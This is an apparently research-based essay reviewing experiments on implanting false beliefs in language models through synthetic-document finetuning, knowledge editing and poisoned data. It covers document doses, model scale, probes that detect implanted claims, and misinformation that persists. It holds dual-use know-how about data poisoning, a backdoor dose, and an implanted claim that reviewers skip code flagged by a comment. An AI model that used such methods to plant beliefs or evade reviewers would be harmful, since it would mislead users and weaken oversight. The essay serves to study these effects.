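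In tests so far, larger models have not resisted absurd claims better than smaller ones, and if anything have resisted them less, even though they have learned more that conflicts with such claims. Wang and colleagues implanted egregious claims in three Claude models of increasing capability and found that belief stayed roughly constant. Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters with the same mix of six claims. Larger models gave answers that matched the false claims as often as smaller ones did on open questions, and more often on the multiple-choice and comparison tests. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, although the training text for those models consisted of invented conversations.

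One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each document, which offsets their greater knowledge of contrary facts. But the researchers developed their method on Llama 70B, where it worked best, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The flat trend among them is weak evidence about the much more capable systems released since. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may eventually train models to question their own beliefs while reasoning. If so, I'd expect models to abandon the egregious claims first, because Qwen already tended to switch back to the truth on those.

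### Can a probe still find the truth?

In the same models, a standard probe of the kind described earlier classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The exceptions were the most egregious claims. However, the probe gave similar results for claims that a model had only read in its prompt, and the prompted models abandoned many of those claims when challenged. A standard probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from a temporary one created by a prompt.

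Slocum and colleagues also built an "adversarial probe", which is trained on implanted claims as well as ordinary ones. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a single model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The implanted true claims are an important control, because without them the probe could succeed just by recognising anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

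This probe detected none of the false events dated after the end of the training data, and it missed three of the five conceivable past events. It identified the less plausible claims as false.

| Class of claim | Model applies it in practical tasks | Model finds the error when criticising a text | Adversarial probe detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | usually | rarely | no |
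| Conceivable past event | usually | rarely | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | usually | rarely | yes |
| Egregious error | less often | often, for the least plausible | yes |

In the row for subtle errors, the model behaves as if it believes the false claims, yet a probe can still distinguish them from true ones using the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied partly on how statistically typical a statement seemed, so they caution against concluding that the model still represents the claims as false. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. An odd claim presumably attracts more of those words than a dull one, so the probe may partly detect how the documents presented the claim.

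### Do absurd claims need more documents?

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to measure the effect of quantity. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models' answers to open and multiple-choice questions strongly favored the conceivable past events and subtle errors. Belief in egregious claims kept increasing up to 40,000 documents, as did scores on the harder test that compares two full accounts.

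These numbers are 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that were enough to implant the gibberish backdoor. The two experiments differ in too many ways for that ratio to mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would also be enough to implant a factual belief.

With the amount of training held constant, belief in the more plausible claims was about as strong in models trained on 2,000 documents about twenty times each as in models trained on 40,000 documents once. Belief in egregious claims was weaker with the smaller set. For example, belief in the claim that human reviewers always skip computer code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it fell from 80 per cent to 50 on open questions.

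Under the formula for the second idealised case, if a claim with prior odds of 10:1 against it reaches even odds after 2,000 documents, a claim with prior odds of 10,000:1 against it should do so after about 6,400. That is within the range the researchers observed. After 40,000 documents, the formula gives the second claim a probability of about 0.98.

That prediction is roughly right for some direct questions but badly wrong for the harder tests, where egregious claims fared poorly even at the full dose. With only one adjustable number, the formula can't describe a model that uses the cube law in calculations and then rejects it. A model would need a larger dose to reach parity if the rival answer were stronger, but that alone can't explain why it reaches parity on one test and not on another. On the harder tests, something must bring back the old answer, perhaps the true account in the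 prompt or other knowledge that conflicts with the claim.

### How well does the model's own prior predict success?

Slocum and colleagues used their own judgement of what is plausible to define the four classes. They also tried two measures taken from the model before training it on the claim. For the first, they asked the model to rate each of the 24 claims on a scale where 1 meant inconceivable, 5 meant false but conceivable, and 10 meant true. The ratings were a fairly weak predictor of how strongly the model would believe the claim after training.

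The second measure predicted success better, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most tests. They took multiple-choice questions that offered both the true answer and the false one, and rescaled the probabilities that the unmodified model gave these two answers to sum to one. In the notation used earlier, the false answer's rescaled probability is σ(*z*), where *z* is its log-odds against the true answer. They then averaged the logarithm of σ(*z*) over the questions about each claim.

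The statistic *r*² compares the errors of a prediction with the errors that would result from guessing the average every time:

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Here *y*ᵢ is the measured rate of belief in claim *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the rate predicted from the prior, and *ȳ* is the average over all claims. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prior predicts no better than the average. Suppose the belief rates for different claims have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An *r*² of 0.6 then leaves a typical error of about 19 points, compared with 30 from predicting the average every time. A claim with a middling prior could still have a high or low belief rate.

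The figure is uncertain because it is based on only 24 claims. Treating it as an ordinary correlation across independent claims gives a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 0.8. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to examine the same question of whether a prior makes a belief resist change.

A subtler problem is that the researchers use the prior to predict the model's final belief, not how far training moved it. If training had done nothing, the prior would still have predicted the final score very well, because the two would have been nearly the same. Training clearly had a large effect here, but part of the correlation may still come from claims the model favoured from the start, such as the false versions of surprising events.

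One likely reason a stated rating predicts worse than a probability is that its scale mixes whether the claim is false with whether it is conceivable. A model that correctly answers that Dustin Johnson joined the LIV Golf league may still rate his refusal as conceivable. The rescaled probability measures only how likely the false answer is relative to the competing answer. It may also have an unfair advantage, since it comes from the same kind of question that the researchers use as one of their tests of belief.

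As expected, the better measure predicts that the baker will be much easier to implant than Lyon. On the illustrative probabilities used before, the baker's rescaled probability against the blacksmith is one third, and Lyon's against Paris is about 0.001. But none of the example claims concerns anything as obscure as a village clock, so this prediction extends the result to a kind of subject these studies didn't test. Like the log-odds, the measure can't show whether the model has any real answer.

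### Which kind of implausibility does the work?

Egregiously false claims contradict a large amount of text and also conflict with other things the model has learned. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts the many documents that support the inverse square law, and it is also inconsistent with orbits, tides, satellites and much of the rest of physics. When an attempt to implant such a claim fails, we can't tell whether the cause was the amount of opposing text or the conflict with the model's other knowledge. Measuring how probable the model considered the claim beforehand doesn't help, since either could make it improbable.

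Individual claims differ more than their classes suggest. Wang and colleagues classify as egregious the claims that cakes bake at 450°F, that arithmetic varies from place to place, and that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. A great many recipes contradict the cake claim, although baking at a higher temperature breaks no law of nature. Hardly any documents explicitly deny that arithmetic varies by place, but almost everything a model has learned about numbers conflicts with it. The dwarf planet claim seems out of place in this class, since astronomers do find dwarf planets. Comparing the cake and arithmetic claims directly would be informative, but an average over the class doesn't show the difference between them.

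Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues fits either explanation. They placed a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims and had little or no effect on the others. The model may have discounted documents only when there was both a warning and a conflicting fact, or the warning may simply have been enough to weaken belief in claims that were already hard to implant.

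The adversarial probe's results slightly favour fit over the amount of contrary text as an explanation. The probe missed most of the conceivable past events but detected the subtle errors. Press coverage contradicts a false report about a golfer fairly directly, whereas few documents are likely to discuss whether Roman concrete absorbs methane. If the amount of contrary text marked a claim as false inside the model, the golfer claim should be at least as easy to detect as the concrete claim. This is weak evidence, because each class has only about five claims and there is no count of the documents that contradict each one.

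A better experiment would separately vary how many documents contradict a claim and how implausible the claim is. Researchers could invent a moon that no other document mentions and train a model on the claim that gravity there follows a cube law. No document would directly contradict this claim, but it fits badly with physics. They could compare it with a false but ordinary claim about a famous person, after counting the documents that contradict that claim. If the claim about the moon were harder to implant, the rule that claims about obscure subjects are easier to implant would need a large exception for implausible ones.

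## Is contradicting an old fact harder than adding a new one?

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a conflicting fact by teaching a model one answer to a question, then teaching it a different answer to the same question. The subject and the type of answer stay the same, so the main difference between the two tasks is that the second answer has to displace the first.

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, mostly using GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. They trained it first on 2,000 short statements, such as one giving an actress's mother tongue as French, then on 1,000 new facts, and finally on 1,000 statements that contradicted those new facts. Afterwards they tested it on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions.

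A model trained to contradict a fact may fail to learn the new claim, return to the old answer when someone rephrases the question, or lose knowledge of other subjects. The table shows the results of adjusting every weight in the model, including in runs with only 100 or 10 contradictions.

| Contradictions taught | New answer given, trained wording | New answer given, other wordings | Unrelated facts still recalled |
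|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 44% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 43% | 24% |
| 10 | 100% | 58% | 11% |

For comparison, the model still recalled about 93 per cent of the unrelated facts after learning the 1,000 additions.

### Does the model learn the new claim?

GPT-2 learned nearly all the contradictions but needed about twice as many passes over the statements as for the additions. When Clemente and colleagues instead fixed the amount of training and adjusted only a small set of added weights, the models learned additions well but contradictions poorly.

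A factor of two is a modest penalty, and the earlier formula for training only on new documents also predicts a modest one. But the model had learned the old claim shortly before, from one short sentence repeated several times. Thousands of documents support Paris in many wordings, so the factor for Lyon could be quite different. The contradictions also came after an extra round of training, which may account for some of the difficulty.

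*FineTuneBench* (2024) found a gap in the same direction in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using finetuning services sold by OpenAI and Google. The models learned updates to existing knowledge less well than new information, and averaged only 19 per cent on questions that tested whether an update generalised. However, the new information consisted of recent news and profiles of people, while the updates concerned medical guidelines and code frameworks. Changes to a code framework may be harder to learn than a profile whether or not they contradict anything.

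*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found a larger gap in a different task, where models had to reason from a premise in the prompt. Finetuning on the task raised accuracy to about 90 per cent when the premise added to what the model had learned, but accuracy stayed near the 50 per cent baseline when the premise contradicted it. The result is only indirect evidence about planting a claim, because the finetuning taught the models how to use premises rather than teaching them the premises themselves.

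*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that is closer to the case of Lyon, because the facts it contradicts came from pretraining. The researchers took 2,000 facts about matters such as capitals, mothers and authors, and replaced each answer with a wrong one, such as Paris for the capital of Germany. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to memorise the false pairs linked by a meaningless token, then used ordinary questions to teach it what the token meant. Before this training, the model could give the true answer for about 30 per cent of the facts.

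| Answer after training on the false version | Facts the model knew before | Facts it did not know before |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false answer | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Both the true and the false answer | 37.2% | not listed separately |
| Only the true answer | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

Whether known facts look harder to change depends on how we define success. If the false answer must replace the true one, the model adopted 29 per cent of the false claims about facts it knew and up to 56 per cent of the others. If the false answer only has to appear, the figures are 66 per cent and 56 per cent, and the known facts look slightly easier to change.

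The higher total for known facts may have the same cause as the earlier finding that models learn little about rare entities. A model that has learned enough about Germany to name its capital may also learn a new capital for Germany more easily. The two groups of facts therefore differ in more than whether the model already has a competing answer. The "unknown" facts may not have been entirely unknown either, since the model gave the true answer to 7 per cent of them after training on the false one. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, but others may come from memories too weak to show up in the first test.

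New material can also contradict itself. *FABLE* (2026) gave Llama 3 8B two conflicting descriptions of the same subject to learn together. In a preliminary test of 100 such pairs, performance was only slightly lower than with descriptions that did not conflict. Neither description had the advantage of earlier training, so this is closer to a conflict between two new claims about an obscure subject than to an attempt to overturn a well-known fact.

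### What predicted success in knowledge editing?

Much of the older evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual stored facts, often by altering selected weights directly. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, treats some of a model's weights as a lookup table, in which a pattern of activations representing France retrieves what the model has stored about it. ROME calculates a small change to the table that makes this pattern retrieve Lyon as the capital while disturbing other entries as little as possible. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

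Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, asked whether a new answer's prior probability predicts how well an edit works. They compared the answer's −log p(*a* | *x*) before and after editing for 2,000 false facts, using three models and four editing methods. In all twelve combinations, answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable after it. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64, so the prior explained between less than 0.5 per cent and about 40 per cent of the variation.

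They also wrote claims about categories, some mild ("a British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and some drastic ("a cat is a kind of plant"). With ordinary finetuning of GPT-2, the correlation on these claims was as high as 0.89. With MEMIT on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the correlation disappeared. The prior therefore matters much more for some methods than for others, and results from direct weight edits may be a poor guide to the effects of training on documents.

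In early checks, Ge and colleagues found no significant correlation between the probability of the old answer and editing success. This is surprising if rival claims are the main obstacle, because a more probable old answer should then be harder to replace. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which the claim about the baker had no strong rival yet needed nearly as much text as the claim about Lyon to reach a probability of one half.

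But these models may have stored few of the old facts strongly. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested unedited models on the original facts in CounterFact, the collection that Ge and colleagues drew on. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed only 18 per cent of them correctly, or 35 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Llama 2 7B assigned the original answer no higher probability than its false replacement in 16 per cent of cases. On another standard benchmark, the figure was 43 per cent.

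Many edits that researchers describe as replacing a fact therefore don't replace anything the model had firmly learned. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call an edit a modification if the model already has the old fact and an injection if it does not, regardless of what is true in the world. Clemente and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching the model the old fact first.

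### Does the old answer come back?

After GPT-2 was trained to contradict old facts, it gave the new answer 99 per cent of the time when questions used the trained wording, but only 44 per cent of the time when they were reworded. Contradiction may not be the cause, since newly added facts can be just as sensitive to wording. When Wu and colleagues taught Qwen 500 invented facts in one wording each, it correctly answered roughly half of the questions in other wordings. Training on ten wordings raised that to 91 per cent.

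What a contradiction adds is an old answer to return to. Ma and colleagues used ROME to plant false facts from CounterFact in Llama 2 7B, and tested the model in increasingly demanding ways:

| Test of the edited model | Gives the new answer | Gives the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 99.9% | not measured |
| Equivalent wording | 74.7% | 2.2% |
| Original prompt after an encyclopedia text about the subject | 55.7% | 26.3% |
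| User doubts the answer | 16.9% | 40.7% |

The researchers had removed the old answer from the encyclopedia text, so related facts about the subject seem to have been enough to bring it back. The last row is weaker evidence, because one of the two challenges suggested the old answer to the model.

Ordinary conversation had a similar effect. The researchers took 50 successful MEMIT edits and had GPT-4 play a user chatting about related topics. In 38 per cent of the conversations, the model went back to the original answer. In one example, the model had been edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, a Stephen King novel, and it contradicted itself when the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist. Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses old answers without erasing them. A claim about who built the village clock would not face this risk in the same form,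 because the model has no earlier answer to return to.

Edits succeeded less often when the subject was popular. Ma and colleagues grouped facts by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page and by how many links the subject has in Wikidata, a public database of facts. On the original prompts, success declined only slightly as popularity rose. On rephrased prompts, ROME's success for the most popular subjects was about 14 percentage points below average when popularity was measured by page views, and 21 points below when it was measured by links. But popularity is only a rough measure of how firmly a model has learned a particular fact. For most types of fact, its correlation with whether the model answered correctly was only 0.1 to 0.3.

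Cohen and colleagues found a much larger difference when they tested what follows logically from an edit. If an edit gives someone a new mother, that person's siblings should change too. They counted only edits after which the model gave the new answer when asked directly. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model got 54 per cent of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. One plausible reason is that a popular subject has more connected facts to revise, each of which still supports the old answer.

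Later editing methods still miss most of the logical consequences of a changed fact. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits to popular subjects, and its own method got 26 per cent of the consequences right, compared with 21 per cent for AlphaEdit, another recent method, and 19 per cent for MEMIT. Both newer methods did much better than MEMIT at leaving unrelated facts about the same subject unchanged. Synthetic documents may have an advantage over all three methods because they can include the consequences in full.

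Popular subjects are harder to edit in some studies, but not in all. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) reports that models did worse on rare facts than on common ones, both before and after editing. Part of the reason is that, where a subject and its answer appeared together in fewer than ten documents, 90 per cent of the facts belonged to relations with several correct answers, so a model could give a correct answer that the test did not expect. This finding and the one from Ma and colleagues could both hold if rarity makes a fact harder to store while popularity makes it easier for the old answer to return.

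### Does contradiction damage other knowledge?

Clemente and colleagues found that recall of unrelated facts fell to 18 per cent after 1,000 contradictions, compared with 93 per cent after 1,000 additions. They saw another large loss when they repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, even in runs where the model failed to learn the contradictions. GPT-J showed the same tendency. They conclude that contradictions are destructive in themselves and suggest that this may be a fundamental limit of current networks.

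The results with smaller batches make that explanation doubtful. If contradiction itself destroys knowledge, ten contradictions should do much less harm than a thousand. When the researchers updated only a few thousand selected neurons, smaller batches tended to do less harm. But when they adjusted every weight, the model recalled only 11 per cent of unrelated facts after ten contradictions, the worst result of the three.

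The damage may instead depend on how far training moves the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and that forgetting increases with the size of the change. Training repeatedly on ten short statements until the model has learned them resembles training on the one repeated sentence. On this view, contradictions are harmful partly because they take more training to learn. The paper also interprets forgetting as a loss of access to facts that remain stored, though it calls its evidence for this indirect. GPT-2 may likewise have retained more than the 18 per cent of facts it could still recall.

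Adding new facts can also damage old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that finetuning a model on facts about new people quickly reduced its accuracy on people it had learned about in pretraining, and that replaying the old facts only partly helped. The paper's explanation is that models give confident wrong answers about people they have never encountered, and that undoing this takes many training steps. Adding a fact about a new subject may therefore also require overturning the model's own guesses.

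In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues trained models on invented facts. The damage to existing knowledge depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the highest rate they list, Qwen learned 98 per cent of the new facts, but its multiple-choice accuracy on existing facts of unrelated types fell from 71 per cent to 41. At the second-lowest rate, its accuracy was 68 per cent, but it learned almost none of the new facts. In GPT-2, contradicting old facts did far more damage than adding new ones, but these results show that adding facts can also damage what a model already knows.

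The GPT-2 experiments probably exaggerate the damage a current model would suffer. The facts that the researchers tracked had themselves been added recently from short statements, so they were perhaps unusually easy to lose, and the training consisted of nothing but contradictions. The Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims, with ordinary web pages mixed in, could still write code and debate. But Clemente and colleagues point out that damage in a large model is easier to miss, because no one can track everything the model knows. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines current Qwen and Gemma models for such damage and links it to the popularity of the facts involved.

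Damage to other knowledge matters to someone writing for a future model mainly because it gives developers a reason to screen out contradictions. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label statements as familiar, new or contradictory, using GPT-2's activations and the weight changes that each statement would cause. The classifiers were right about 95 per cent of the time on facts from pretraining. A filter like this would block the pages about Lyon and let through those about the baker. However, the test was easy because many of the "new" statements described obviously invented things, such as a floating academy reached through the clouds. A false but ordinary claim about a real village would be harder to classify.

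## Why do some experiments find well-known facts easy to overturn?

Experimenters have overturned facts that should be hard to change because models learn them from thousands of documents. After brief further training, a small model named Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France, and experimenters have also got eight models to prefer other false capitals. Other experiments found that facts with popular answers break more often than others when someone updates a model, and that the statements with the highest model confidence can shift the most.

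This is serious evidence that a long written record does little to protect a fact once a developer trains a finished model on text that omits the record. But none of these experiments shows that overturning a well-known claim takes fewer documents than planting an obscure one, because none reports both figures.

### Can a short training run replace Paris with Marseille?

Churina and colleagues took 52 well-established facts, such as the cheetah being the fastest animal and the square root of 49 being 7, and paired each with a believable wrong answer. They wrote both versions as social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and academic prose. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these passages alone, and varied the share that gave the wrong answer.

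| Share of passages that are false | Model answers that match the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and about 64% for the largest model |

Typically, another 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither version. So at the highest shares, roughly three quarters or more of the answers that matched either version matched the false one.

When every passage was false, preferences began to shift visibly after only about 1,000 training steps, which at 1,024 tokens a step is at most 20,000 tokens for each fact. Implanting each claim took Slocum and colleagues 1 to 5 million tokens, though in a much larger model and with harder tests. For a while, the Qwen models could also generate explanations that supported their new answers, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons (it contains two). With more training,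 the false answers remained, but the explanations became repetitive or turned into unrelated chat.

So training did overturn well-known facts in these models, but the new text contained only the 52 facts. The many older pages that treat Paris as the capital could influence the outcome only through their earlier effect on the weights. This is the case from the earlier arithmetic in which the false claim's final probability equals its share of the new documents.

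The results are close to that prediction. When a tenth of the passages were false, 8 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers were false and 64 per cent were correct, so false answers made up 11 per cent of the two combined. When half the passages were false, that share was between a third and a half across the four models. The comparison is loose because the formula gives a probability for one question, while the experiment counts answers to many. The results show little sign of the amplification that Churina and colleagues suspected.

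Churina and colleagues also report that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, which would directly contradict the rule. Their evidence is weak. They list the "best" and "worst" questions in each run by number, without measuring how often any of the facts appears in ordinary text. They also treat a more negative final log-likelihood difference as a larger shift, but the final value alone doesn't measure how much a preference changed.

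Some of the false passages hardly contradict the truth either. For a question about the rubber object hockey players hit back and forth, the true answer is "puck" and the false one is "ball". Two of the sample passages are about street hockey, where players often use a ball. A fact like this might be easy to overturn because the fact and the new text can both be true.

### Do models act on a false capital?

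In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight open models on short statements that gave countries false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements for each chosen country. They trained control models on the same statements with the true capitals. When they compared the true and false cities as endings to a sentence about the capital, the models trained on false statements ranked the false city above the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

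The researchers then used a guessing game to test whether this preference affects a decision. A board holds eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" It isn't shown the board or told that its answers will be used to make a decision. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers.

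For any two cards, exactly four of the seven questions list one city and not the other, so a single wrong answer doesn't change the rule's pick. Berlin beats Paris only if the model's answers favor Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break favors Berlin. Because the game never appears in the training text and the rule never changes, a different pick can only come from different answers.

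| Model | Prefers the false capital directly | False card picked, control model | False card picked, falsely trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of false picks by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. These figures somewhat understate the effect, because the rule can select a third city when a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin. Gemma's overall accuracy fell from 88 per cent to 62. Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false capital in nearly every direct comparison, but it still picked the true one 96 per cent of the time.

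Error correction explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest Qwen model gave the answer that fit the false capital on 42 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for control models. Most of the direct preference had disappeared before the rule combined any answers.

The direct test also makes a slight preference for the false claim look like a complete reversal. For the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the training text kept 465 true statements about each capital. The models preferred the false capital in 54.5 per cent of cases when 500 false statements were added, and in all cases when 1,000 were added. But their average preference for the false capital after 1,000 false statements was only 0.61 and 0.57, where 0.5 means no preference either way. False statements then made up 68 per cent of those about each capital, so the models'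 preferences roughly matched the mix in their training text. With 100 false statements, or 18 per cent of the total, the smallest model's average preference was 0.17.

But a narrow lead can't be the whole reason for the weak effect on decisions. In one extra run for each of these two models, Tian and Rizoiu removed all the true statements. Picks still moved from the true to the false capital on only 4.2 and 1.5 per cent more boards than ordinary disagreement between control models would produce.

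What probably matters more is that the direct test closely resembles the training sentences and the game does not. A model can learn to finish "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" while its judgement of a list of cities changes very little. An example about currencies fits this account. When the researchers asked one falsely trained model for the currency of Chile's capital, it answered with the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Only four such prompts passed their checks, all from a single trained model, so the example shows that the false capital can affect a later answer, not how often it does. (A model can also recall Chile's currency without considering its capital at all.)

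Decisions can also change while the direct answer stays correct. After 500 false statements, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model switched from the true card to the false one. Training on the false statements had nearly eliminated its preference for the true capital in these cases, but a test that records only which capital the model prefers showed no change.

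The false answers persisted when training continued on other text. Tian and Rizoiu continued training with geography statements that left out the chosen countries, and the number of prompts that drew a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about those countries restored the preference for the true capitals. On this evidence, restoring an overturned fact requires documents that state it again.

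A model can be trained to prefer the right answer again and still be unable to use it. In one version of the experiment, the false statements replaced the true ones, and the models were corrected afterwards. The corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96 per cent of the time but picked the right card on only 11 per cent of boards, slightly worse than chance. Control models with the same extra training picked the right card on 88 per cent. The corrected models chose the false capital on just 25 of 825 boards, so the false belief itself doesn't explain their failures. Their true-or-false answers had become close to random. When the false statements were added to the true ones instead of replacing them, the models kept most of their ability to use the answer.

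### Can a false story outlast its number?

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real piece of misinformation and found the opposite pattern. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action of some kind against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

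The researchers trained a small Qwen model on data in which 100 short passages based on the posts made up 1.76 per cent of the tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the passages or on neutral text, with three runs of each. Then they asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

| Training text | Answers that assert arson arrests |
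|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others described 13 or 133 arrests, so searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately, and showed that the model learned the story from the wording rather than the number. When passages referred to arrests for arson, the model made the arrest claim in 7 of 12 answers if they gave the true figure of 24, and in 8 of 12 if they gave 183. When passages referred to charges, the model never made the claim, whichever number they gave.

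In the first experiment, the share of replies that gave 183 as the count of charges fell from 22 in 48 to 3 in 48 as training went on. But the replies still tended to be far too high, and the models became slightly worse at decisions that depended on whether the count exceeded 50 or 100. Some of the drift in answers was unrelated to the posts, since models trained on neutral text also began to answer 133.

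One hundred passages may have affected a model's briefings, when 1,000 false statements about a capital barely affected its choice of card, because the claim about arrests was much more like the one about the village clock. Few documents describe that particular police update, and arson arrests fit well with everything else a model has learned about bushfires. The model never made the arrest claim in the researchers' tests before training, but it presumably hadn't learned a firm competing account. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used such different tests. A request for a briefing on the fires directly prompts the model to tell the story, whereas the guessing game doesn't prompt it to state the false capital.

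### Do facts with popular answers break more easily?

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* describes experiments on four recent Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers built a network of about 430,000 facts, linking those that share a person, place or other entity. In each experiment they replaced one true answer with a false one, such as Paris with Lyon, and finetuned a model on 150 questions and answers that taught the change, mixed with 500 on other matters. They then tested the model on linked facts that it had previously gotten right.

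The study's main measure, the flip rate, is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. It averaged 36 per cent across the four models and was consistently higher for facts with popular answers. An answer's popularity is the number of facts in the network that point to it.

The researchers claim in their summary of findings that popular knowledge is more likely to change under a direct update, but their flip rate measures only changes to neighbouring facts, not to the updated fact itself. After an update that moves the French capital to Lyon, for example, it might measure whether the model still gives the right country for Toulouse. The researchers do check whether each false answer took hold, but they don't report separate success rates for popular and rare targets, which are needed to test whether well-known facts are harder to overturn.

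Their measure of popularity also applies to the answer rather than the whole claim. The fact that our village lies in France has a very popular answer, though hardly anyone has written that fact down. An entity's number of links in the network correlates only moderately with how often it appears in Wikipedia (*r* = 0.41). ESPN and Dell Technologies have many links but appeared just once in the sample of Wikipedia text. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the popularity of entities, not the frequency of whole statements.

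Restricting the test to facts the model already got right doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. A model that has learned nothing about where a small company is based will often be right if it guesses "the United States". The test would count this guess as a correct, popular answer, yet very little training might change it. If many correct answers were guesses like this, popular answers would flip more often even if firmly learned facts were the most stable. The researchers could check for this by keeping only facts that the model answers confidently in several different wordings.

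The paper also reports that updates to popular facts damage their neighbours more than updates to rare facts do, but its results are mixed. In one comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, with ten targets in each group, updates to rare facts flipped an average of 85 per cent of the tested neighbours, compared with 80.5 per cent for updates to popular facts.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from contradiction, because the experiments include no control that trains on true answers in the same way. When other researchers ran that kind of control, much of the harm appeared without false training data. Tian and Rizoiu found that training Qwen3.5-9B on a false capital for Spain lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by 4.4 percentage points, but training on the true capital lowered it by 4.1. Churina and colleagues attribute a loss of common-sense reasoning to their false passages, but their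 3-billion-parameter model's scores fell by 0.12 to 0.16 on average with false passages and by about 0.15 to 0.17 late in a run with none. These comparisons weaken the earlier argument, based on GPT-2, that contradiction is destructive in itself.

Developers could make well-known facts harder to overturn by also training the model to keep some of its original answers, which in effect puts part of what it learned earlier back into the new training. When the researchers who built the fact network did this with 100 questions that had popular answers, the average flip rate on Qwen3.5-9B fell from 80 to 68 per cent. Questions chosen at random or with rare answers helped less.

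### Do the most confident beliefs move furthest?

Another set of experiments used linear probes on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, before and after synthetic document finetuning. The documents supported one of three egregious claims from Wang and colleagues, about baking, the dwarf planet or arithmetic. The probes scored each statement between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The 360 measurements covered the claims themselves, statements that each claim makes more likely, the negations of those statements, and unrelated controls.

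Statements with scores that started near 0 or 1 tended to change more than those that started in the middle. Low scores mostly rose and high scores mostly fell, with a rank correlation between starting score and change of −0.67 for the consequences of a claim and −0.39 for their negations. Taken at face value, this means that a strong prior does not make a statement harder to overturn.

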